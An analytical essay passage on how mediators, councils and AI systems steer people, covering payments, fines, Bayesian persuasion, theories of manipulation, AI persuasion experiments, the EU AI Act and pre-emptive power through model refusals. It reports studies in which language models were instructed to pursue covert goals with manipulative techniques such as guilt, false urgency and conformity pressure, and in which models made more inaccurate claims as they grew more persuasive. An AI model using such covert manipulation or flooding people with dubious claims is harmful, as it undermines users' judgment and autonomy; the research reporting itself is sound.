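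Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on simulated players in four standard test games, including a small poker game and one in which two drivers compete for ride requests. All the players used the same learning algorithm. The mediator computed the best equilibrium beforehand, usually the one with the highest total payoff, and paid nothing for the first ten rounds. It steered the players to the best outcome in all the games, usually with a modest cap on payments. Higher caps worked faster but cost more. These experiments show that, with simulated players, the method can work long before the theorem guarantees it.

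### Targets that need advice

Payments alone can't reach every equilibrium cheaply. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 1 point each if they match and lose 1 point each if they don't. The mediator wants them to do as badly as possible. In the worst equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin to choose, and they earn nothing on average. Zhang and colleagues show that a mediator that can only make payments cannot keep them at this equilibrium. The players can match instead, for a total of 2 points, and to keep them mismatched the mediator would have to pay each of them at least 2 points every round.

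The mediator can succeed if it also gives advice. It tosses a separate coin for each player and privately recommends A or B. A player told to choose A has no reason to disobey, because the other player is equally likely to choose A or B. Following the advice is therefore an equilibrium, and the mediator can steer players to it with the same kind of promises and small bonuses as before.

Advice can also coordinate people in ways they could not manage separately. The city's assistant could suggest that half the commuters leave at eight and the other half at nine. If a resident told to leave at eight expected the others to follow their advice, she would have a good reason to follow hers, since the road would be no emptier at nine.

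### A fine that nobody pays

Now replace the promise to the lone stag hunter with a fine of 0.6 on anyone who hunts hare.

| You hunt | The other hunts | No mediator | With the promise | With the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Hare | Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Stag is again the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Both hunt stag and get 1 point each, and nobody pays the fine. An auditor who compared the two schemes after the hunters had settled down would find the same behaviour and no payments under either. But a hunter who refused would get 0.5 under the promise, as he could without any mediator, and −0.1 under the fine. By the test that compares refusal with the baseline, the promise is an offer and the fine is a threat, even though the fine leaves both hunters better off than when they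 hunted hare.

So we cannot tell whether people were coerced from records of what they did and what money changed hands alone. Economists have had little need to distinguish coercion from payment. Kamenica (2019), for example, lists contingent payments and the threat of violence together as incentives.

A better estimate of people's preferences would not solve the problem. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a mediator that starts out knowing nothing about the players' preferences can learn them by paying the players. With a single player, it keeps adjusting the payments to keep her total reward as low as possible, until all her actions are equally attractive. If it then has to pay €40 more for the tram than for the car, she must value the car €40 more than the tram. But this method recovers only the differences between her actions. If a change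 lowers her payoff by the same amount whatever she does, she has no reason to act differently, so the mediator can't detect the change from her behaviour.

Suppose the mediator instead fines a hunter 0.6 only when both hunt hare. If the other hunts stag, the payoffs are the same as under the promise. If the other hunts hare, stag earns 0 instead of 0.6 and hare earns −0.1 instead of 0.5, so each is 0.6 lower. Learners who respond only to differences between their options would behave identically under the two schemes, even while still learning. During those early rounds, the mediator would pay hunters under the promise and collect money from them under the fine, so a ledger would show which scheme was in force only if it covered rounds before the hunters settled.

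Fines can also keep players at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium without any money changing hands, which promises of payment can't do. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* lets the designer use taxes as well as subsidies and aim for any combination of actions, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The mediator could fine Ann 0.6 for hunting hare and Ben 0.6 for hunting stag. Ann would then hunt stag alone and get nothing, Ben would get 0.5, and neither would pay a fine. A mediator who could only make payments would have to pay 1 point a round for the same outcome. An observer who knew Ann's original payoffs and saw that nobody was paying her could tell that something else was keeping her from hunting hare. When the target is an equilibrium, as in the original stag hunt, the observer can't infer even that from her behavior.

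### The prosecutor's investigation

A steering body can also leave payoffs alone and control what people find out, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which rules out payments. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result honestly.

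If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Report incriminates | Report clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
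| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. Those she acquits are certainly innocent. The prosecutor can't get more convictions, because at least half of those she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she draws the correct conclusion from every report. But the investigation doesn't make her right more often. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. She also convicts 30 innocent people who would have gone free if the prosecutor had investigated thoroughly or not at all.

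An assistant that decides which comparisons to show could do the same. Suppose the tram is the better choice on 30 per cent of trips, and residents take it whenever the chance that it is better is at least 50 per cent. If the assistant recommended the tram on all of those trips and on three in seven of the others, residents would take it on 60 per cent of trips. Even if the assistant published this rule, they would have no reason to ignore the recommendation, because the tram would be the better choice on half of the trips for which it was recommended.

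The effect depends on how much certainty people demand. If the judge convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions. Robertson similarly finds that persuasion is less effective when the judge is highly loss-averse. The effect also requires that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but many steering bodies face no such rule. The prosecutor must also control what evidence comes to light, because an unexpected witness could upset the plan. A resident with a second source of travel advice would be harder to steer.

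Here too, we cannot tell from the outcome how it came about. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If zealous colleagues designed every investigation to maximise convictions, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so only 20 per cent of defendants were guilty. But the same conviction rate is also possible if 70 per cent of defendants were guilty, including all of the convicted and half of the acquitted.

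### Bad targets and fixed games

These methods work whether or not the target is good for the people steered. Suppose the owner of a deer park wants both hunters to leave the stags alone. He promises 0.6 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. If the other hunts stag, a hunter now earns 1.1 from hare and 1 from stag. If the other hunts hare, he earns 0.5 from hare and nothing from stag. Both therefore hunt hare and earn 0.5 each, when they could have earned 1 each by hunting stag. The owner pays nothing, because neither hunts stag. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues show in *Manipulation in Games* that a malicious designer can often hurt players by more than it spends, and in some cases without spending anything.

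*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar bribe, devised by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme in which people vote on a fact and earn a reward, *P*, if they vote with the majority. An attacker promises slightly more than *P* to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the false answer loses. Voting for the false answer then pays at least as well as voting for the true one, whatever the others do. If everyone votes for the false answer, it wins and the attacker owes nothing.

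Banning fines does not rule out threats, because an outsider can threaten one player by promising to pay another. *Game Manipulators* (2023) analyses an outsider who demands a fee for leaving a game alone and, if he doesn't get it, commits to paying one of the players to act differently. In the stag hunt, he could tell Ann that unless she pays him, he will give Ben 0.6 for hunting hare. Ben would then always hunt hare, and Ann could get no more than 0.5. If the two had been hunting stag together, she would be better off paying any fee below 0.5.

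Zhang and colleagues also take the game as given. Their players have fixed preferences and cannot leave, and the 0.5 for hunting hare is one of the payoffs. Suppose hares had been worth 1.2 until the mediator drove most of them off the land. Both hunters would have preferred hare before then, whatever the other did, but now a promise that costs the mediator nothing is enough to make them hunt stag. The model does not distinguish this mediator from one who found the hares already scarce, although on Zimmerman's account of the kidnapped worker, that difference determines whether a proposal is coercive. Paying the players to learn their preferences doesn't resolve this, because it shows the mediator only what they prefer among their current options, not why they have so few.

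## Advice, persuasion and manipulation by AI systems

Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, city residents make mistakes in their reasoning. They skim, get tired, feel guilty and copy their neighbours, and an assistant that talks to them every day can make use of this. Suppose a resident of the invented city asks for a car slot tomorrow morning, but the council would rather she took the tram. The assistant could tell her that the tram will probably be 12 minutes quicker, book the tram and leave her to change the booking, or ask her what her children will think of a mother who still drives.

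Telling her about the 12 minutes is rational persuasion, booking the tram by default is a nudge, and the question about her children is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence that is open about its aim and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so that it succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. A nudge changes how options are presented to someone. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

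These definitions settle the easy cases, but philosophers disagree about how to classify harder ones, such as when the assistant mentions a true and relevant fact for a reason it doesn't disclose.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weak point in someone's decision-making. Much of what software could do fits this definition. For example, if the assistant detected that a resident agrees to almost anything after ten at night, and saved its tram suggestions until then, she would probably never notice.

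But people also manipulate each other in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to do X instead of Y. He could nag her, or he could threaten to sulk or withdraw his friendship if she does Y, which most people would call emotional blackmail. The threat works only if Tonya knows about it. A defender of the hidden-influence account can say that Irving still hides his motive, but Tonya may recognize his motive too and give in anyway.

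Many philosophers hold instead that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. This explains why the nagging counts as manipulation, since it wears Tonya down without giving her anything to think about. The account has more trouble with manipulators who use good reasons. Suppose the assistant tells a resident only true things about the tram but leaves out Thursday's strike, and she reasons flawlessly from what she has been told. We could say that the omission subverted her reasoning, but then a barrister's closing speech might count as manipulation too. The account is also too broad, since shouting "Duck!" at someone bypasses their reasoning but is a kindness.

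*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as the most influential. On this account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her feel guilty when he knows she has done nothing wrong, but not if she has let him down and he tells her so because he thinks guilt is the right response. Noggle's account draws the line between a fair reproach and a guilt trip in about the right place, which the other accounts struggle to do.

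This account gets sincere fanatics wrong. A preacher who terrifies a child into attending services, believing that terror is the proper response to missing one, is correcting the child's emotions by his own standards. The account is also hard to apply to software. Suppose engineers train the assistant to maximise tram bookings, and through trial and error it starts mentioning people's children because doing so increases bookings. The engineers never considered whether guilt was appropriate, and it's unclear whether the assistant has standards of its own to depart from.

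The philosopher Michael Klenk's proposal suits this case better. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they don't mind whether their influence helps the other person see what reasons they have. A system tuned only for bookings fits this description almost by design. Klenk's account also makes much ordinary advertising manipulative, which some people will happily accept.

### Why it can be wrong without a threat

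The resident who ignores the question about her children still gets her car slot at the usual price. Refusing leaves her at the baseline, so by the test for threats the council has not threatened her, and she has lost no alternative. Emotional blackmail is a borderline case. Irving proposes to leave Tonya worse off than before by sulking, so he is threatening her as well as manipulating her, but a sulk is usually too mild to coerce anyone.

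Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that manipulation can do. The process is harmful because the manipulator tries to subvert a person's judgment, and the outcome is harmful if the person ends up with a belief or choice that is bad for them. Even if the tram had been the better choice, and making the resident feel guilty had saved her 12 minutes, the council would still have treated her judgment as an obstacle, and she would be no better at judging the next trip.

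A good enough reason can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. For example, few people would blame someone who tricked a drunk friend into giving up his car keys. But a few minutes' travel time is not a good enough reason for a council to manipulate residents every morning.

Manipulation is also usually harder to contest than coercion. Parents who lose child benefit for driving know what happened and who did it, so they can complain or vote the council out. But residents who have been manipulated into feeling uneasy about driving may not be able to identify anything to complain about.

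### Nudges, and whether they survive disclosure

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudging popular with governments through their book *Nudge* (2008). They defend it on the grounds that somebody has to arrange the options and no arrangement is neutral. A cafeteria must put some food at eye level, and a booking system must show something first. They conclude that the arrangement may as well help people do what they would themselves judge best, provided that anyone who disagrees can easily choose otherwise. They also adopt a publicity condition from John Rawls, which says that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens in public.

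The usual objection to nudges is that they exploit the weaknesses they are meant to correct. A tram default works partly because some residents don't notice it and others can't be bothered to change it. A council that relies on this is using residents' inattention for its own ends, even if those ends are good.

Some nudges help people reason, such as a reminder that a permit is about to expire. Even a default can act as advice, because a resident may infer from it that the council thinks the tram is the better option for most people. So whether a particular nudge is manipulative depends on why it works.

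One way to test whether a nudge depends on being hidden is to tell people about it and see whether it stops working. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say, with a default choice already set. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both cases. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found in a laboratory experiment that a default contribution to climate protection also kept its effect when they disclosed it.

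Persuasive text seems to survive a related kind of disclosure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. (It said who had written the message, which is less than saying what the message was for.)

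These results are evidence against the objection that defaults work only in secret, but much less so against the objection that they exploit people's weaknesses. A resident can know exactly why the council preselected the tram and still be too tired at half past six to change the selection.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for software that collects data on each user, arranges choices differently for each person, and keeps updating the arrangement as they respond. The cafeteria shelf, by contrast, is the same for everyone and stays put until someone rearranges it. Hypernudges make the publicity condition harder to meet. The council can announce that the tram is the default, but it would struggle to defend a million different screens that change overnight, and it may not know what they look like. Neighbours also can't discover the nudge by comparing notes if they assume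 they are all seeing the same thing.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

So far, personalisation doesn't seem to make political arguments much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Giving a model information about the participant added 0.43 points to its effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Akbulut and colleagues note that other researchers have found larger effects from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, so this isn't settled.

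Facts made more difference. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing experiences, both have a good reputation among campaigners but did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

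The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

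The falsehoods may not have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the result fits the rest of their data, in which inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims a model made. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

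In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed one of ten UK policies with either a language model or a human persuader, without being told which. Some of the human persuaders were randomly chosen laypeople, and the top tenth of them got £10. The others could win prizes of up to £1,000. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the issues for everyone and did about eight hours of paid research.

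| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached by a tool that showed them how they had done and what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching led them to use more facts but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

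The coached debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap in persuasiveness closed. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because the limit cut everything the models wrote, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But people's ratings of the models' arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well the model understood them or how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

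In form, this was influence by argument, because the models offered evidence for a position and people could reject it. But people couldn't tell good evidence from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the other person felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

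Hackenburg and colleagues mention three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with people weighing arguments, although the arguments may be false. The third is a mental shortcut, and a persuader who deliberately relied on it would be manipulating people on most accounts. We can't tell from the experiments which of these happened, and quite possibly all three did.

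The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. An assistant that people use every day could repeat itself, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

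### From opinions to actions

A council that wants fewer cars needs residents to act, and facts appear to matter less for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 people in the UK and had language models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, talking about the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with talking about a neutral topic.

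The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, providing information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, from which the model could choose as it went along, got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Some of the strategies in the mixture sound uncomfortably like those on the Stanford Encyclopedia's list, including stirring up emotion, getting people to anticipate regret, and moving them from a small commitment to a bigger one.

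Still, plain information about the issue had more than two-thirds of the effect of the full mixture. Most of the people it moved to sign were probably sympathetic already, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among prior supporters. Getting someone to act on a view they already hold intrudes less than changing the view, but emotional pressure can still make it manipulative.

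Results for donations were similar. In one round of the 2026 contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Its success suggests that information about an action's effects can move people to act. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect.

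### Telling a model to manipulate

None of these experiments deliberately compares argument with trickery. The Google DeepMind evaluation comes closest. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants gave an initial view, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over a set of cards with arguments. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided, for example, whether to sign a petition or stake bonus money on an investment. (The charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone so at the end.)

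The model had a covert goal in every chat. In half of them, it was told to pursue the goal with particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another language model then checked replies from the public policy chats only for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It identified at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had not.

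More than tripling the rate of manipulation made little difference to what people believed or did. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures and neither beat the other. On finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing views or getting people to invest. The exception was health, where only the manipulative version reversed more views than the cards did, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

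When a model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to come to agree with it. They were more likely to agree when it attacked some other group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might well appeal to guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

Together with the work on factual claims, this suggests that AI systems can change people's minds about politics without emotional tricks. A government that wanted to steer opinion could get most of the effect by supplying many arguments for one side.

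The influence may still have been dishonest. On the hidden-influence account, the model arguably manipulated people in both halves of the experiment, because it concealed its goal in both. The eight techniques mostly match the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning, so counting them misses a model that argues calmly for a side it hasn't admitted to taking. A fairer comparison would need a third version, which Akbulut and colleagues didn't test, that told people at the start which way it wanted to push them.

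### One conversation and a million conversations

People can object to this kind of influence because of what an assistant did to one person, such as lying to her, frightening her or playing on her guilt. She would have that complaint even if the assistant had never talked to anyone else. People can also object to the pattern across all the conversations, which raises the questions of who can shape the views of a whole population, in whose interest, and who can check them. Most public criticism of online manipulation is of the first kind, but when a population is being steered, the pattern often matters more.

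In Lazar's evenly divided electorate, moving each voter by a fraction of a per cent decides the result. No individual voter has much of a complaint, because the influence would probably have failed on any given person and may have consisted of true statements. But whoever influenced the electorate as a whole chose the government. Asking each voter for consent wouldn't fix this, because a voter can agree to hear an argument but can't agree on everyone else's behalf that one company should make it.

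The persuasion experiments make the problem more pressing, because if quantity of argument is what persuades, influence goes to whoever can produce and deliver the most. In the work on human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could rent the same models, the companies that build them could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. On the other hand, cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a rich one, and a population that hears more arguments could be better informed if the arguments are accurate.

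AI influence can also do harm even when it fails to change anyone's opinion. People who believe that a machine has planted their neighbours' opinions have less reason to listen to those neighbours, even if the belief is false.

The two kinds of complaint need different remedies. Stopping an assistant from lying or exploiting guilt would resolve the personal complaint, but the city would still have a single honest assistant giving a million people the council's side of every question.

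### What the EU's AI Act forbids

European law deals mainly with the personal complaint. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI system only when several things are true together:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
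- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "manipulative". The European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. These techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The Commission's examples include background sounds or images that make users anxious, and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses, where these lead to significant harm. The ban doesn't cover persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

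The Act's ban is closest to the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reasoning. It doesn't require secrecy, because the Act's recitals also cover techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. The company doesn't have to intend the harm either, and the guidelines extend the ban to systems that pick up manipulative behaviour in training without anyone planning it. An assistant that learned to use guilt because guilt increased tram ticket sales could therefore qualify as manipulative, although it is hard to classify it that way on Noggle's account.

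It would still almost certainly be legal under this article, because a resident who takes the tram out of misplaced guilt has not suffered significant harm. The article would be much more likely to apply to a system that used false urgency to push people into risky investments. Akbulut and colleagues think that anyone testing a model before its release should look for manipulation itself, regardless of its effects. One of their reasons is that testers can reliably measure a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. Another is that an attempt to manipulate people can harm them even if it doesn't change what they believe or do.

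They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The recitals to the Act allow for harm that builds up over time. It is much less clear whether a trivial harm to each of a million people could reach the threshold.

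## Removing options, and dependence on a single system

Residents who would lose child benefit for driving, or who feel guilty about it, can still drive, but not once the assistant has no car slots left, whatever they think of the tram and however much they would pay. They also have no order to disobey, because the council hasn't given one.

A speed limit shows how removing an option differs from forbidding it by law. A parent rushing a bleeding child to hospital can break the limit, and if the police fine her, she can tell a court that she had no choice. Drivers who think the limit is absurd can break it together, in public, as a protest. But if their cars won't go above the limit, neither the parent nor the protesters can break it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, use a similar example and point out that the car slows its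 driver down without commanding her to slow down.

### Pre-emptive power

Lazar calls power "pre-emptive" when it determines what people can do, instead of telling them what to do and punishing those who disobey. Removing options is the clearest case, but he also counts creating options and using software to keep adapting nudges to each user.

A digital lock on an e-book, for example, stops readers from copying a page. Copyright law lets people copy short passages for some purposes, such as criticism, and courts decide when someone has gone too far. The lock blocks copying for any purpose, so no court gets to decide whether the copying was allowed. Since 1998 American law has also generally banned breaking such locks, so a reader who breaks one may be disobeying a law as well. Meta's boundary around avatars blocked hugs between friends as well as groping. Meta decided to impose the boundary,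 and it later decided to let users switch it off or apply it only to strangers.

Developers of language models remove options by filtering requests and answers and training the models to refuse. Lazar argues that although companies describe this as governing the model, its real target is the user, such as someone who wants instructions for a bomb. In one training method, Constitutional AI, one copy of a model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and another copy ranks them against a written list of principles. The developers then train the model to give the sort of answer that ranked higher. Anthropic's first list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other things, and left the model to weigh the principles because it didn't rank them. Anthropic's January 2026 version sets priorities, but the model still has to apply them to each request.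 Unlike drivers, who can look up a speed limit, users can't look up exactly what a model will refuse.

Lazar claims that political philosophers have largely neglected this kind of power. Their theories of authority mostly concern what entitles a state to make laws, coerce people who break them, or be obeyed. He tests these theories on an imaginary virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where most residents spend most of their time. Nobody there can hit anyone or steal anything, and software blocks any message that doesn't meet the designers' standards. The designers need no laws, threats or obedience, yet it still makes sense to ask who gave them the right to decide which messages people can send, so authority must involve more than those three things. He concludes that authority is the right to govern, which means settling a community's norms, putting them into practice and, if necessary,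 enforcing them. The governed then have a duty not to resist or interfere, rather than a duty to obey.

Lazar also thinks that law has two "accidental virtues". It has to be public, because states don't have the resources to watch everyone and so rely on most people to obey it unprompted. It can also be resisted, because people can break it. He compares this to insurance, which makes lucky people subsidise unlucky ones only because nobody can tell in advance who will be which. Software that makes an act impossible works just as well when nobody knows about it. In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) see a further obstacle to resistance in systems that rank and score people. These systems shape behaviour directly, without having to persuade anyone, and people often find them irresistible to use.

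How much publicity people lose depends on the design. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews user studies which found that people generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative. A resident at least knows what to complain about if the assistant tells her that it won't book her car, and why. If it just leaves car slots off the list, she may assume the road is full.

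### What the law leaves out

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a commentary on Lazar's lectures, argues that he should start by asking what options people need to avoid oppression, rather than who holds power and what gives them the right to it. On her view, anyone who restricts those options owes people a justification, whether or not they use force. Feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young had taken this approach to families, jobs and social norms for decades, so she finds more relevant philosophy than Lazar does. Her approach also covers restrictions that no particular person imposed, which aren't steering but can be just as unfair.

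Jørgensen also argues that whether people can resist a restriction depends on the kind of option it removes, not on whether law or software imposes it. Options she calls formally social, such as being married, having credit or scoring a touchdown, exist only because an institution or practice provides for them. An institution can remove one by failing to provide for it. Under coverture, American law treated a married woman as an extension of her husband, so she had no way to keep property in her own name, and there was no prohibition she could break. Generic options, such as speaking or selling things, are much harder to block, online or off, because people can do them in many ways. When protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, their supporters got past online filters by posting walls of text that repeated the words for "good", "yes" and "correct".

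Lazar's full reply, in *The Algorithmic City*, is due from Oxford University Press. In the 2024 text of his lecture, he already grants that states use pre-emptive power too and that law and software differ in degree, but he argues that the difference is large. Most of what people can do in the physical world doesn't depend on the law making it possible, whereas software allows only what someone has enabled. Designers can also adapt software to each user and change it overnight, much faster than anyone can change walls or statutes.

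Jørgensen seems right about what makes an option easy to remove, but people can often challenge a gap in the law in ways they can't challenge a company's software. One of her examples is Italy, which in 2023 recognised only the biological parent in same-sex couples. The authorities in Padua began removing non-biological mothers from birth certificates. Couples fought such decisions in court, and in May 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that the law must also recognise the second mother when a couple has a child through fertility treatment abroad. Horizons users who disliked the boundary could only ask Meta to change it.

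### An assistant that won't buy meat

Suppose your AI assistant won't buy meat because its developer's ethical rules forbid it. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether the developer is coercing you. They define coercive power as the ability to restrict people's freedom to act as they wish, which doesn't require a threat. They say the coercer, if there is one, is primarily whoever set the rules, and the assistant is only the means. The coercion would be indirect, as it is when an abusive partner limits what you can do with your bank account.

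On their view, whether you are coerced depends on whether you can still buy meat. If you can easily use another assistant or buy the meat yourself, you are no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, or whose bowling club doesn't allow men to wear skirts. It would be different if the assistant had become the "de facto or de jure standard" for shopping, so that you couldn't get meat without it except with great difficulty or expense. They infer that we can prevent this kind of coercion by ensuring that several differently aligned systems are always available for every purpose.

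One odd consequence is that a developer could become a coercer without doing anything. Suppose one of twenty assistants won't buy meat. If the developers of the other nineteen go bankrupt and the butchers close, that assistant's refusal becomes coercive. Zimmerman, who thinks that only the kidnapper coerces the stranded factory worker, would probably say that the remaining developer coerces nobody, because it did nothing to put meat out of reach. Anderson, who treats control over things people need as a source of coercive power, would be more inclined to call it coercion. Either way, the developer would owe people a justification because, like the designers of Pre-Emptopolis, it would be deciding for everyone, in this case what they could eat.

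If people could choose among differently aligned systems for every purpose, some refusals that most people want would also stop working. If one assistant in twenty will explain how to make a nerve agent, it matters little that the other nineteen refuse. Somebody therefore has to decide which refusals all systems should share, and competition between systems doesn't settle who that should be.

### What it costs two residents to leave

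Whether someone can easily go elsewhere is partly a matter of arithmetic. Over a period such as a year, write

- *S* for what a person loses by staying with a system that restricts her
- *L* for the one-off cost of leaving it
- *G* for what the best alternative lacks, compared with the present system without the restriction.

She does better by leaving if *S* > *L* + *G*.

A second assistant wouldn't help residents exceed the cap of 160,000 car slots, since both assistants would book from the same slots. Suppose instead that the road has room, but the council's assistant won't book a car for any trip the tram could serve. A company then launches a rival assistant that will. The city's software lets each resident link only one assistant to their account.

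Lena and Omar would each lose €40 a month by taking the tram. Moving to the rival would take Lena an evening, which she values at €60, and the rival charges €10 a month. Omar would pay the same fee, and the move would take €100 worth of his time. He also claims housing and child benefit, which the rival can't handle, so he would have to claim in person and lose another €40 a month in working time.

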